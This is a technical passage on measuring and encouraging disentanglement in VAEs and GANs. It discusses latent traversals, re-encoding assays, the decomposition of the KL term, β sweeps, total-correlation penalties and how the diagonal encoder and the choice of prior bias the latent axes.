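Karras and colleagues wanted a latent space made of linear subspaces that each control one factor. Path length is a sensible measure of this because a strongly warped code will usually have longer paths. But the subspaces need not line up with individual latents, and rotating the code leaves path length unchanged because the frames are the same and the random end points are just as likely under a Gaussian prior. Separability has the same limitation, since a boundary that separates an attribute can rotate with the code.

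*OOGAN* (2019) argues that path length cannot show whether a linear change mixes several factors, and that a latent that changes nothing gets the best score. *The Hessian Penalty* (2020) reports path length as a disentanglement metric for models without encoders, but also calls it "a measure of smoothness", which is more accurate.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2019) went further and treated smoothness as disentanglement. In *Disentangled Inference for GANs with Latently Invertible Autoencoder*, they characterise disentanglement by Lipschitz continuity, a cap on how fast the image can change per unit of code. They found path lengths of 207.48 in a generator's input code and 74.65 in its intermediate code, and concluded that the intermediate code was more disentangled. They also cite a stricter condition, JᵀJ = aI, where J holds the rate of change of every pixel with every latent, I is the identity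 matrix and a is a constant. It requires all latents to change the image at the same rate and in orthogonal directions. Rotating the code by a matrix R turns JᵀJ into R(aI)Rᵀ, which equals aI, so a code that meets this condition still meets it after any rotation.

Detecting a rotation of the latent code requires measuring along its axes. In *Where and What?*, Zhu, Xu and Tao (2021) took a code for Shapes3D with one latent for wall colour and one for floor colour, and rotated it step by step. The latents stayed independent at every angle, but the total perceptual distance along an axis was smallest when that axis lined up with one of the two colour factors. They used this result to build a score, traversal perceptual length, which sums the distances along every active latent from −4 to 4.

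Whether this score detects the rotation depends on how the distance combines changes. Suppose one unit of size and one unit of position each change the picture by 1. A unit step along a latent of code B changes size and position by 0.71 each. If the distance adds the two changes, the step counts as 1.41 and the score detects the rotation. If it takes the square root of the sum of their squares, the step counts as 1, the same as in code A, and the score misses the rotation. Zhu, Xu and Tao also found that the score can favour models that omit factors. Across 1,800 models trained on dSprites, the score's rank correlation with Eastwood and Williams's label-based disentanglement score was 0.44, and it rose to 0.72 among models with more than four active latents.

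### What a traversal adds

A latent traversal does depend on the axes, because it moves along one of them. In code B, a traversal of z₁ from −2 to 2, with z₂ held at 0, starts with a small object on the right and ends with a large one on the left. The pictures change as smoothly as in code A. The number of factors that change is therefore what matters in a traversal, and a viewer looking mainly for smooth change may miss the second factor. A viewer may even describe both changes as one, for example "the object is approaching from the right".

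Flattering examples are easy to pick. A model with ten latents and a thousand test images yields ten thousand traversals, and a figure has room for perhaps ten. Watters and colleagues followed a better practice, showing traversals from the model with the median disentanglement score and leaving out only the latents that carried no information.

The range of a traversal matters too. In a code rotated by 10 degrees, moving z₁ from −0.5 to 0.5 shifts the position by only 0.17, which may be less than a pixel, whereas moving it from −3 to 3 shifts the position by about one unit. *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (2023) runs each latent from the lowest to the highest value observed in the data. For one latent of a model trained on photographs of lemons, this range was −3.75 to 3.64. A standard Gaussian falls outside ±5 less than once in a million draws, so strange pictures from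 beyond that range are weak evidence of how the model treats real images.

*Quasi Monte Carlo methods enable extremely low-dimensional deep generative models* (2026) uses a code with two latents confined to a square, so a traversal can cover the whole space. Most changes were smooth, but some were abrupt, apparently at the boundaries between classes. A short traversal around one image could easily miss them.

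A latent that mixes two factors can look disentangled when it is traversed from only one starting image. The lemon model's latent controlled zoom. Zooming in on a centred object only makes it larger, but zooming in on an object near the edge also pushes it outwards. We can write such a decoder as size = z₁ and position = z₂ × 2^z₁. Starting from z₂ = 0, the position stays at 0 for every value of z₁, so only the size changes and the traversal looks disentangled. Starting from z₂ = 1, raising z₁ from 0 to 1 also moves the object from position 1 to position 2.

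Some factors also look alike. On a plain background, an object that grows and an object that comes closer produce the same pictures, so a latent that mixes the two seems to control one property. People can describe colour by its amounts of red, green and blue or by its hue, saturation and brightness, and a traversal that follows one description exactly will look mixed to someone who expects the other. Evaluators have to decide which factors count before looking at the pictures, and finding out whether other people would see the same factors requires tests with human users.

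A bad traversal can also mislead. In code B, no single latent controls size alone, but moving along the diagonal of the plane changes only size. Watters and colleagues looked for such cases by encoding a grid of known object positions and plotting where the points landed in the two most informative latents. Even the lowest-scoring of 15 models with their new decoder arranged the positions in a nearly perfect but rotated grid. They consider it a flaw that the score they used penalises the rotation. Carbonneau and colleagues also argue that a metric should tolerate a rotated code whose factors are otherwise separate. Both positions fit the definition by Higgins, Amos and colleagues that counts code B as disentangled.

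### Measuring a traversal by re-encoding

Leeb, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*, replace the viewer's eye with the model's own encoder. Their method, latent responses, has three steps:

1. Draw a code from the prior, decode it, and encode the resulting image.
2. Replace latent j of the original code with a fresh random value, keep the other latents, and decode and encode again.
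3. Compare the two re-encoded codes latent by latent.

The response of latent k to latent j is

Mⱼₖ = √(½ × average squared change in latent k).

The factor of one half is there because the squared difference between two independent draws from a standard Gaussian averages 2. If the decoder ignores latent j, Mⱼⱼ is near 0, which often indicates posterior collapse. If the encoder recovers the new value exactly, Mⱼⱼ is 1. A large response in another latent k means the two latents are entangled in the decoder, as when a model stores an angle in a pair of latents. The method averages over many starting codes and the whole range of each latent, so it avoids several ways that single traversals mislead.

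It requires no labels, so it cannot distinguish code A from code B. If the encoder recovers every code exactly, changing one latent before decoding changes only that latent after re-encoding, whatever that latent represents. Both codes then have responses of 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere.

Leeb and colleagues therefore add a version that uses known factors. They take the new values for each latent only from images that differ in just one factor, and record how strongly each latent responds. Suppose the old and new values both come from images that differ only in size. In code A, z₁ has a response of 1 and z₂ has none. In code B, both have a response of 0.71, as they also do when the images differ only in position.

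The causal disentanglement score is the sum of each latent's largest response to any factor, divided by the sum of all responses. It is 2/2 = 1 for code A and 1.41/2.83 = 0.5 for code B, where 0.5 is the lowest possible value with two factors. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, these scores become 1 and 0. On Shapes3D, models with 12 latents scored from 0.44 at β = 1 to 0.71 at β = 8.

Re-encoding also helps find errors that can't be found from correlations alone. In one model trained on Shapes3D, latent 4 was correlated with the object's size, so a prediction-based score partly attributed size to it. Replacing latent 20 changed the size and also shifted latent 4, but replacing latent 4 did not shift latent 20. To resize the object, someone would have to adjust latent 20.

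The measurement is reliable only if the encoder accurately encodes the decoder's images, even when the altered code lies far from the codes of real images. Otherwise, the response reflects the encoder's errors as well as the decoder's behaviour. Leeb and colleagues also acknowledge that their tools depend on some alignment between the axes and the information in the code. Their experiments used small benchmark data sets, so it is less clear how well the method works for large models of natural photographs.

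## Setting the weight on the KL term

People who want a more disentangled VAE usually start by raising β, the weight on the KL term. But that term combines several quantities, and only one of them measures whether the latents are independent of each other.

### What the KL term contains

The aggregated posterior q(z) is the approximate posterior averaged over the whole data set. One samples from it by picking an image at random and then sampling a code for that image. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, start from log q(z|x) − log p(z), the quantity that the KL term averages. They add and subtract log q(z) and the summed log-densities of the individual latents, Σⱼ log q(zⱼ). If the prior has independent coordinates, averaging over images and codes gives

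average KL term = I(x; z) + TC(z) + Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ)).

The mutual information I(x; z) measures how much the code reveals about which image it came from. The total correlation TC(z) is the divergence of q(z) from the product of the latents' individual distributions, and it is zero only if the latents are independent across the data set. The last part measures how far each latent's individual distribution is from its prior.

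For example, suppose the encoder for codes A and B adds noise with variance 0.01 to each latent, and its means are scaled so that each latent has an overall variance of 1. We can compare these codes with a skewed one that stores size in z₁ and the blend (s₁ + s₂)/√2 in z₂. All values are in nats.

| Code | Information | Total correlation | Divergence from the prior, latent by latent | KL term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
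| Code A | 4.61 | 0 | 0 | 4.61 |
| Code B | 4.61 | 0 | 0 | 4.61 |
| Skewed code | 4.27 | 0.34 | 0 | 4.61 |

The skewed code has the same KL term as the others but carries 0.34 nats less information about the image, because its latents carry some of the same information. Removing the skew therefore improves the training objective even at β = 1. Turning code B into code A would not improve it, since the two codes have the same values in every column.

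Because β multiplies the whole sum, raising β increases the penalty on information as much as the penalty on dependence. In codes A and B, the KL term consists entirely of information, so a larger β can only make them less informative.

### What one latent costs

Each latent in code A adds ½ ln(1/0.01) = 2.3 nats to the KL term, which becomes 9.2 nats of loss at β = 4. A latent this precise is worth keeping only if it lowers the reconstruction error by more than 9.2 nats. Otherwise, training can lower the loss by making the latent noisier or by removing all information from it.

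Ichikawa and Hukushima (2023), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of VAEs*, calculated the best compromise between reconstruction and the KL term, weighted by β, for a VAE with a linear encoder and decoder, plentiful data and a decoder noise variance fixed at 1. Let v be the variance of the data along the direction in which a factor changes the pixels. The best code keeps ½ ln(v/β) nats about the factor if β is below v, and nothing otherwise. Their derivation uses the replica method, a heuristic from statistical physics, so it is not a rigorous proof.

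In the earlier example, the image changed at a rate of 10 per unit of size and 4 per unit of position, which makes v equal to 100 and 16. If the two factors change the pixels in orthogonal directions, the formula applies to each separately:

| β | Nats about size | Nats about position | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | 1.39 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.61 | 0.69 | 8 |
| 16 | 0.92 | 0 | 32 |
| 64 | 0.22 | 0 | 80 |
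| 128 | 0 | 0 | 116 |

At β = 16, the position latent is in posterior collapse, meaning its approximate posterior equals the prior for every image. More training data would not reverse this. The model stops encoding position before size because position has a smaller effect on the pixels, even if it matters more to the user.

Collapse is useful when a model has more latents than it needs. Ichikawa and Hukushima (2023), in *Learning Dynamics in Linear VAE*, found the same collapse threshold by analysing how training proceeds. They also studied a model with two latents for data with one factor. The spare latent fitted the background noise when β was smaller than the noise variance, and collapsed when β was larger. They call the resulting codes disentangled at every β, but mean only that the encoder's weight vectors for the two latents are orthogonal. Latents that mix two equally strong factors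 through a 45-degree rotation would also meet that condition.

### Why a larger β might help

*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) attributes the benefit of a larger β to limited capacity. If the KL term has to stay small, the best code holds only the information that most improves the reconstruction. On dSprites that is position, because drawing a shape a few pixels out of place greatly increases the reconstruction error. As the limit loosens, the code stores position more precisely, until storing another factor, such as scale, would improve the reconstruction more.

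To explain why the new factor gets its own latent, Burgess and colleagues first argue that this is a natural way to add it while keeping similar images close together, which training already favours because the encoder's distributions for different images overlap. They acknowledge that this alone would not stop the axes from rotating, so they add that factors with different effects on the reconstruction need different amounts of noise, which an encoder with a diagonal covariance matrix can provide only by placing the factors in different latents.

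"Understanding disentangling in β-VAE" tests the order in which factors enter by training a decoder on the true dSprites factors, with learned scaling and noise for each, while raising the target for the KL term from 0.5 to 25 nats. Below 5 nats, the model encoded only horizontal and vertical position, with equal capacity for each. Scale appeared in the reconstructions at 7.3 nats, shape at 15.4 and rotation at 23.8. This is good evidence about the order, but it doesn't show that a VAE would find these factors, because the model received them already separated.

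The equal shares also leave the choice of axes unexplained. If both position coordinates need the same noise, the argument gives no reason to expect horizontal and vertical axes rather than two diagonals. The rotated position grids that Watters and colleagues found are consistent with this.

Burgess and colleagues turned the idea into a training method with the loss

reconstruction error + γ |KL term − C|.

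Burgess and colleagues set γ to 1,000 and raised the target C from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 training steps on dSprites. Locatello and colleagues call this model AnnealedVAE. On a coloured version of dSprites, it produced sharp reconstructions, and the traversals showed position, size, shape, rotation and colour changing separately. Burgess and colleagues did not report disentanglement scores for it. *Closed-Loop Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement with β-VAE Distillation and Diffusion Probabilistic Feedback* (2024) argues that a hand-set schedule is hard to control across data sets and might even harm disentanglement.

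C also limits more than the information a code holds about which image it came from. The dSprites data set has 737,280 images, so that information is at most ln 737,280 = 13.5 nats. When the KL term reaches 25 nats on dSprites, at least 11.5 of them must come from the mismatch between the aggregated posterior and the prior.

Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*, argue that β mainly controls how much the clouds of different images overlap. For a Gaussian encoder and prior, they prove that after rescaling the latents by √β, the β-VAE loss equals the ordinary VAE loss minus

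½(β − 1) ln |S|,

plus a constant, where S is the covariance matrix of an image's cloud. A larger β thus rewards noisier codes. With too little overlap the code acts as a lookup table in which neighbouring codes can belong to unrelated images, and with too much overlap it says little about any image.

Mathieu and colleagues qualify the impossibility theorem by noting that encoder noise can make a strongly warped code reconstruct worse than a smooth one. Training can therefore favor some codes over others that would be equivalent without noise. Under a standard Gaussian prior, it still can't distinguish a code from its rotations unless the encoder's diagonal covariance matrix breaks the symmetry.

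They also trained 100 networks per setting on dSprites and found that raising β with a standard Gaussian prior did not improve disentanglement. Scores varied greatly between networks that differed only in their random seeds. But Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, used the same score with ten seeds per setting and got the best average for a β-VAE at β = 4. The benefit of a larger β on dSprites therefore seems to depend on details of the model and its training, so it may not carry over to a new data set.

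Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, describe training as a trade-off between the rate R, which is the average KL term, and the distortion D, which is the reconstruction error measured as a negative log-likelihood. They prove that

H − D ≤ I(x; z) ≤ R,

where H is the entropy of the data. An ordinary VAE minimises R + D, so if one model has a rate one nat higher than another and a distortion one nat lower, their evidence lower bounds are equal even though their codes hold different amounts of information.

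They demonstrated this on MNIST with a decoder that predicts each pixel from the code and the preceding pixels. These four models had the same architecture and differed in β:

| β | Rate | Distortion | Evidence lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 156 | 4.8 | −161 |
| 0.15 | 120.3 | 8.1 | −128 |
| 1.0 | 6.2 | 74.1 | −80.3 |
| 1.1 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | −80.6 |

The last two models have almost the same lower bound. But the model with β = 1.0 kept the digit's class and stroke width in its code, while the one with β = 1.1 did not use its code and returned a 3 when given an 8. A decoder this powerful can model digits without using the latents, and several of the paper's other models with such decoders collapsed even at β = 1.

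Alemi and colleagues recommend reporting rate and distortion separately, which reveals collapse immediately but does not reveal a rotation.

### Penalising only the total correlation

If the aim is independent latents, it makes sense to put the extra weight only on the part of the KL term that measures dependence. Kim and Mnih proposed this in a model called FactorVAE, whose loss is

reconstruction error + KL term + γ TC(z).

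Chen and colleagues independently proposed β-TCVAE, which multiplies the total correlation by β and keeps a weight of 1 on the other two parts. *Variational Mutual Information Maximization Framework for VAE Latent Codes* (2020) notes that the two objectives are the same when γ = β − 1. At γ = 35, the skewed code would have an extra loss of 11.8 nats, and codes A and B would have none.

The total correlation is hard to calculate because q(z) depends on every image in the training set. FactorVAE estimates it with a second network:

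1. Sample a batch of codes from the encoder.
2. Shuffle each latent separately across another batch, which breaks the dependence between latents but leaves their individual distributions unchanged.
3. Train the second network to distinguish real codes from shuffled ones.
4. Average the network's log-odds that a code is real over the real codes.

This estimate was consistently too low in Kim and Mnih's experiments, but the true total correlation still fell during training, and a larger γ lowered it further. β-TCVAE instead estimates q(z) from the clouds of the images in the current batch, weighted to correct for the fact that the batch always includes the image that produced the code. This estimate is also biased, but it doesn't require training another network. Both methods penalise dependence between the dimensions of sampled codes, so the dimensions of the mean, which users usually take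 as the code, can remain correlated.

Kim and Mnih compared the models at similar reconstruction errors, which matters because a model could otherwise lower its total correlation by discarding information. To compute their score, they held one factor fixed and tested whether the latent that varied least identified that factor. On dSprites, with a reconstruction error of about 45 for both models, FactorVAE averaged about 0.82 at γ = 40 and the β-VAE about 0.73 at β = 4. On Shapes3D, the best average scores were similar, but FactorVAE had a slightly lower reconstruction error (3,515 against 3,570). The best single model of each type scored 1.00 on Shapes3D, although traversals from other seeds showed that both methods had difficulty separating shape from scale.

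Chen and colleagues found a similar advantage with their own score, the mutual information gap (MIG), which measures how much more information the most informative latent carries about a factor than the second most informative one. β-TCVAE had the highest median on dSprites and on synthetic 3D faces, although half of its runs could still perform poorly. On images rendered from computer models of chairs, it also learned the chair's material and the rotation of the legs on swivel chairs, two subtle properties that the β-VAE missed. Chen and colleagues suggest that representing these properties takes more information in the code, which β-TCVAE penalises less heavily.

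Penalising total correlation is therefore better supported than raising β on the whole KL term, at least on these data sets. When Chen and colleagues removed the penalty on information entirely, the results did not change significantly, which suggests that total correlation was the part worth weighting. *A Revisit of Total Correlation in Disentangled Variational Auto-Encoder with Partial Disentanglement* (2025) also treats total correlation as the effective part, but *Disentangling Granularity* (2025) describes the role of the information term as still controversial.

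Kim and Mnih point out that low total correlation is not enough for disentanglement. If every latent but one collapses, the total correlation is zero, even though a single latent cannot represent several factors separately. Code B also has a total correlation of zero, but its failure is less obvious because it keeps all the information.

### Why disentanglement scores fall at large β

In *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs*, Vu, Wan and Wei (2026) trained convolutional VAEs with 15 latents on dSprites, Shapes3D and the real photographs in MPI3D. They trained for 150,000 steps at β = 1, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256, with ten seeds per setting. They measured MIG and SAP, which works like MIG but uses how well each latent predicts a factor. On all three data sets, both scores peaked at an intermediate β and fell at large values, most markedly on MPI3D.

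Vu and colleagues attribute the fall to lost information. If no latent carries information about a factor, the gap between the best and second-best latents is zero. A low score can therefore come from a code that mixes the factors or from one that has lost them. Checking the KL term and the reconstruction error helps to distinguish these cases.

The λβ-VAE, proposed as a remedy, adds λ times the squared difference between the input and its reconstruction to the loss. After 150,000 steps, training continued for another 50,000 with λ set to 0, 4, 8, 16 or 32. Positive values of λ lowered the reconstruction error and reduced the drop in MIG and SAP at large β.

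This shows that restoring pressure to reconstruct can restore the scores, but it is less clear that λ does anything a smaller β could not. For a Gaussian decoder with noise variance fixed at 1, adding λ gives exactly the same best solution as replacing β with β/(1 + 2λ). For example, β = 32 with λ = 8 is equivalent to β = 1.9. The equivalence is not exact for the decoder used in the image models, but adding λ still shifts the balance towards reconstruction. The procedure also resembles the gradual release of capacity, since it starts with a heavy KL penalty and then loosens it. Lowering β for the last 50,000 steps instead of adding λ would have been a useful comparison.

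Vu and colleagues also prove that for linear VAEs with Gaussian data, the updates derived from the loss converge to a code with no information whenever β is above 1. They confirmed this in simulations with 100 observed variables, ten latents and five factors, running 50 trials per setting. Both the theoretical updates and ordinary gradient training collapsed once β exceeded 1, while a positive λ preserved information even at β = 32.

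This seems to contradict Ichikawa and Hukushima, whose linear model keeps information about size until β reaches 100. The difference is that Vu and colleagues let the decoder learn its noise variance. Suppose that v = 100, β = 4 and the noise variance starts at 1:

1. With that noise, the best code leaves a squared error of 4 in the direction of the factor.
2. The decoder raises its noise variance to 4 to match the error.
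3. The higher noise variance makes reconstruction errors cheaper, so the best code becomes less precise and the error rises to 16.
4. The noise variance follows to 16, and the next round takes both to 64.
5. The next error would be 256, but ignoring the latent gives an error of only 100, so the latent collapses.

Any β above 1 eventually gives the same result, although values close to 1 take more rounds. With a fixed noise variance, step 2 never happens, and the model keeps using the latent as long as β stays below its threshold.

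The theorem also assumes that the decoder can learn a full covariance matrix, so that noise can grow only in the directions the latents describe. If all pixels share a single learned variance, detail that the latents do not capture can keep that variance stable. For example, with 100 pixels, two active latents, β = 4 and a variance of 1 in each of the other 98 directions, the shared variance settles at about 1.07. A latent with v = 100 would then stay active.

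The theorem therefore does not show that every practical β-VAE collapses above β = 1. The image models of Vu and colleagues had no learned noise variance, and their scores peaked above β = 1 and then declined gradually. Thresholds for models with fixed noise describe that pattern better. Ichikawa and Hukushima also trained nonlinear VAEs on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. They found that the generated images were best at a moderate β and got worse as β increased further and the models collapsed.

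Vu and colleagues acknowledge that keeping information in the code does not make the factors identifiable. Their remedy can prevent a model from losing size and position, but the model may still learn code B.

### Running and reading a sweep

A sweep over β trains the same model at several values of β to show what improves and what gets worse. Before starting, it is important to check how the software scales the loss. If it averages the reconstruction error over 4,096 pixels but sums the KL term over latents, β = 1 has the same effect as β = 4,096 with both terms summed. Doubling a fixed decoder noise variance also has the same effect on the best solution as doubling β. Values of β from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers define the loss in the same way.

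A reasonable procedure is:

1. Fix the decoder's noise variance, or record it in every run if the decoder learns it.
2. Start with a β small enough for good reconstructions, and double it until nearly all latents have collapsed.
3. Train several seeds at each value. Ten is a reasonable start, but the variation that Mathieu and colleagues found means that small differences in average scores may be chance.
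4. Record the reconstruction error, the total KL term and the average KL term of each latent on images held out from training.
5. Save reconstructions of the same images at every β, including images that differ in small but important factors.
6. If some images have factor labels, measure how well the whole code predicts each factor as well as how well the latents separate them.

Raising β gradually at the start of training (warm-up) is fine, but runs should reach their final β early enough for training to converge at that value. Ichikawa and Hukushima analyzed a linear VAE with one latent and found that a well-chosen warm-up sped up training without changing the solution it converged to.

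The measurements are most useful when read together:

| Change as β rises | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Each latent's KL term falls and reconstructions blur slightly | The code is storing the same factors less precisely |
| One latent's KL term reaches zero and the reconstruction error hardly changes | The latent was spare, or its factor affects few pixels |
| One latent's KL term reaches zero and a visible property disappears from the reconstructions | The model has lost that factor |
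| Disentanglement scores and the prediction of factors from the whole code both fall | The code is losing information |
| Disentanglement scores fall but the whole code still predicts the factors well | The factors are mixed or spread over several latents |

The second row needs care, because the average error can barely change when the model loses a small but important factor. Checking against labels or closely inspecting the relevant images can show whether the latent was spare.

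The best way to compare a β-VAE with FactorVAE or β-TCVAE is to plot each method's disentanglement score against its reconstruction error and compare the scores at the same error, as Kim and Mnih did. Comparing the methods at the same penalty weight would be misleading because β and γ multiply different quantities.

Without labels, a sweep over β can still rule out values that erase visible factors or leave spare latents fitting noise. It cannot identify the most disentangled of the remaining models, because none of the label-free measurements distinguishes code A from code B.

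## Choosing the prior and the form of the encoder

A standard Gaussian prior is rotationally symmetric, so matching it cannot favour code A over code B at any β. Yet Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) point out in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* that β-VAEs consistently produce codes whose latents line up with factors. The encoder's diagonal covariance matrix, which the designers of VAEs probably chose for convenience, explains much of this alignment.

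### What a rotation costs a diagonal encoder

An encoder with a diagonal covariance breaks the rotational symmetry when the latents have unequal σ, because it cannot output the correlated Gaussians that a rotation would produce.

It is easy to calculate how much that mismatch lowers the evidence lower bound. Stühmer, Turner and Nowozin (2019), in *Independent Subspace Analysis for Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, start from the fact that this bound equals the log-probability of the image minus the KL divergence of the approximate posterior from the true posterior, the exact distribution of codes for that image. A rotation does not change the image's log-probability, so it can lower the bound only by increasing the divergence.

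Suppose that for some image the true posterior has variance 0.01 for size and 0.25 for position, with no correlation between them. In code A, a diagonal Gaussian matches it exactly and the divergence is zero. In code B, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Both latents have a variance of 0.13 and their correlation is −0.92, so the true posterior is a narrow ellipse lying diagonally across the axes.
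2. The best diagonal Gaussian has to stay inside the ellipse, so it is much narrower than 0.13. Its precision (one divided by the variance) in each latent is the average of the original precisions, 100 and 4. This gives a precision of 52 and a variance of 0.019.
3. The remaining divergence is the logarithm of the arithmetic mean of the precisions over their geometric mean: ln(52/20) = 0.96 nats.

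The cost depends on the angle and on how unequal the variances are:

| Rotation | Variances 0.01 and 0.25 | Variances 0.01 and 0.02 | Variances 0.01 and 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10° | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 20° | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 45° | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0 |

A penalty of 0.96 nats is small compared with a loss of 80 nats, which is typical for MNIST. But if most images have similarly unequal variances, training pushes the code in the same direction for all of those images. This push disappears when the variances are equal.

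This also suggests how a larger β can help even though a rotation does not change the KL term. For a linear decoder with noise variance 1, each true precision is 1 plus the squared rate at which the image changes with that factor, so the squared rates in the example are 99 and 3. With the same decoder and β = 4, the 45-degree rotation adds 2.9 to the loss, compared with 0.96 at β = 1. Stühmer and colleagues likewise argue that β mainly strengthens a bias that the ordinary VAE already has. They consider this dangerous because the same bias removes latents needed to represent the data.

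### From encoder noise to orthogonal directions

Rolínek and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the loss people implement in practice, with squared error for reconstruction. Their argument has five steps.

**Separate the active latents from the passive ones.** An active latent has a σ² far below 1. A passive latent is in posterior collapse, and the decoder ignores it. For active latents σ² is negligible next to −ln σ², so the KL term is approximately

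½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² − ln σⱼ² − 1),

summed over the active latents only. In β-VAEs trained on five data sets, this approximation came within 3% of the true KL term early on and stayed there for at least 90% of training.

The reconstruction error is the error from decoding the mean code plus the extra error from encoder noise. The extra error is roughly Σⱼ σⱼ² gⱼ², the same penalty that makes decoders smooth.

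Rotating the mean codes and undoing the rotation in the decoder changes neither the reconstruction error from the mean code nor the sum of the μⱼ². If these and the KL term are held fixed, the product of the σⱼ is fixed too, and the only remaining choices are how to divide the precision among the latents and how to rotate the code.

For a fixed product of the σⱼ, noise adds the least reconstruction error when σⱼ² gⱼ² is the same for every latent, so latents that affect the image more get less noise. In the earlier example, with rates of 10 for size and 4 for position, equal noise of σ = 0.1 added an error of 1.16 in both codes. If code A instead uses σ = 0.063 for size and 0.158 for position, the product is still 0.01, but the added error falls to 0.8. Code B cannot reduce its error this way because both of its latents change the image at the same rate, 7.6.

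The lowest possible loss grows with the product of the rates, which is 40 in code A and 58 in code B. Each rate is the length of an arrow in pixel space that shows how the image changes with one latent. Rotating the code changes the lengths of the arrows and the angle between them, but not the area of the parallelogram they span. The product of the lengths is at least that area, and equals it only when the arrows are perpendicular. The rotation that lowers the loss most therefore makes the decoder's local directions perpendicular.

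This resembles principal component analysis (PCA), which describes data by orthogonal directions, starting with the one along which the data vary most. Zietlow and colleagues prove that, for linear VAEs, minimising the reconstruction error added by the noise gives exactly the PCA axes. For nonlinear models, the theorem of Rolínek and colleagues is more limited, because it describes the best solution with the other parts of the loss held fixed and does not guarantee that full training finds it.

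To test the mechanism, Rolínek and colleagues trained a β-VAE whose encoder could output any covariance matrix, so that rotating the latent space no longer raises the loss. They scored the models with an adapted version of MIG on dSprites and on two artificial data sets made by embedding a square in three or six dimensions.

| Data | β-VAE, diagonal covariance | β-VAE, full covariance | Plain autoencoder |
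|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Square, linear embedding | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Square, nonlinear embedding | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.59 |

On dSprites, the full-covariance model was hardly better than an autoencoder with no KL term, and its decoder was almost as far from orthogonal as a random one. Scores varied widely between runs, but the diagonal model had the highest average on all three data sets.

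Simon and colleagues ran a similar test in 2026, replacing the diagonal Gaussian in a β-VAE with a normalizing flow and keeping the rest of the model the same. A flow can match the prior more closely, so disentanglement should have improved if it came from independence. Instead, it got worse on both data sets by all five scores. Over ten seeds, the average MIG fell from 0.11 to 0.04 on dSprites and from 0.23 to 0.06 on Shapes3D. A flow also changes how the clouds of different images overlap, so the comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of orthogonality. Together with the full-covariance results, though, it is strong evidence that the diagonal encoder causes much of the disentanglement that people credit to the prior.

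Replacing the diagonal posterior with a more flexible one is a standard way to improve a VAE as a model of the data, but it can remove the main pressure towards aligned axes.

### Orthogonal axes need not be meaningful

The mechanism aligns latents with directions of unequal local variance. It therefore does not determine the axes for two factors whose effects are orthogonal and equally strong, as those of horizontal and vertical position often are.

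If the factors have overlapping effects on the image, a diagonal encoder can favour axes that mix them. Suppose two lamps light the same scene, and their brightnesses are independent and standard Gaussian. Raising either brightness by one unit changes the image by a vector of length 3, and the cosine between the two vectors is 0.8. The decoder noise has variance 1. If the code has one latent per lamp (code A), restricting the encoder to a diagonal covariance lowers the ELBO by 0.37 nats. If the code is rotated by 45 degrees, so that one latent holds the total brightness and the other holds the difference between the lamps (code B), the restriction doesn't lower the ELBO at all. Training therefore favours code B. That might suit someone who wants to adjust the picture's exposure, but switching off one lamp would mean changing both latents.

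Stühmer and colleagues found the same kind of error in a small ICA problem with three known components. Even when training started from the true model, β = 1 made the learned components more orthogonal than the true ones. At β = 5, one component disappeared and the other two became orthogonal.

In a nonlinear VAE, the relevant variance is local. Zietlow and colleagues illustrate this with a cloud of points made of many small clusters, each tilted relative to the whole cloud. A linear VAE aligned with the cloud, and a nonlinear one with the clusters. They attribute much of VAEs' success on dSprites and Shapes3D to local variance that happens to match the factors. When they altered the images slightly to remove this match, disentanglement scores fell sharply.

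### Priors that favour some axes

Since the standard Gaussian's symmetry is part of the problem, an obvious remedy is a prior without that symmetry. Mathieu and colleagues tried two alternative priors in their dSprites experiments.

One prior was a Gaussian with a different variance for each latent. At a given reconstruction error, it scored better than the standard prior, and better still when the model learned the variances. The proposed explanation is that a latent with a larger prior variance can carry more information, so it tends to encode a more important factor. This assumes equal encoder noise in every latent. If the encoder can set each σ freely, rescaling the latents turns this prior into the standard one without changing the loss. In that case, the improvement must come from how training proceeds, so it may not carry over to another architecture.

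The other prior was a product of Student-t distributions, which have heavier tails than a Gaussian. A rotated code no longer fits this prior, because mixing independent non-Gaussian variables makes them more nearly Gaussian. At β = 1, heavier tails improved the scores but made reconstruction slightly worse. With very heavy tails, the scores fell but stayed above those for the Gaussian.

They also tested a prior for sparse codes, in which each latent is usually close to zero. It draws each latent from a narrow Gaussian with variance 0.05 in 80% of cases and from a standard Gaussian in the rest. On Fashion-MNIST, the codes became much sparser only when the loss also included a separate penalty for the difference between the aggregated posterior and the prior. Trousers, dresses and shirts then mostly used different latents, and varying one latent changed the gap between trouser legs. These results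 are evidence of sparsity and some interpretable latents, but they do not measure disentanglement because Fashion-MNIST has no recorded factors apart from the class.

Breaking the symmetry can also favour the wrong axes. Stühmer and colleagues show this with the positions in dSprites, which fill a square evenly. Their distribution is flat along the horizontal and vertical axes but triangular along the diagonals, with a peak in the middle. A Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak and heavy tails, fits the triangular distribution better. If each latent is scaled to variance 1 and encoder noise is negligible, the KL term under this prior is 0.14 nats lower for a code aligned with the diagonals than for one aligned with the horizontal and vertical axes. A prior flatter than a Gaussian favours the horizontal and vertical axes instead.

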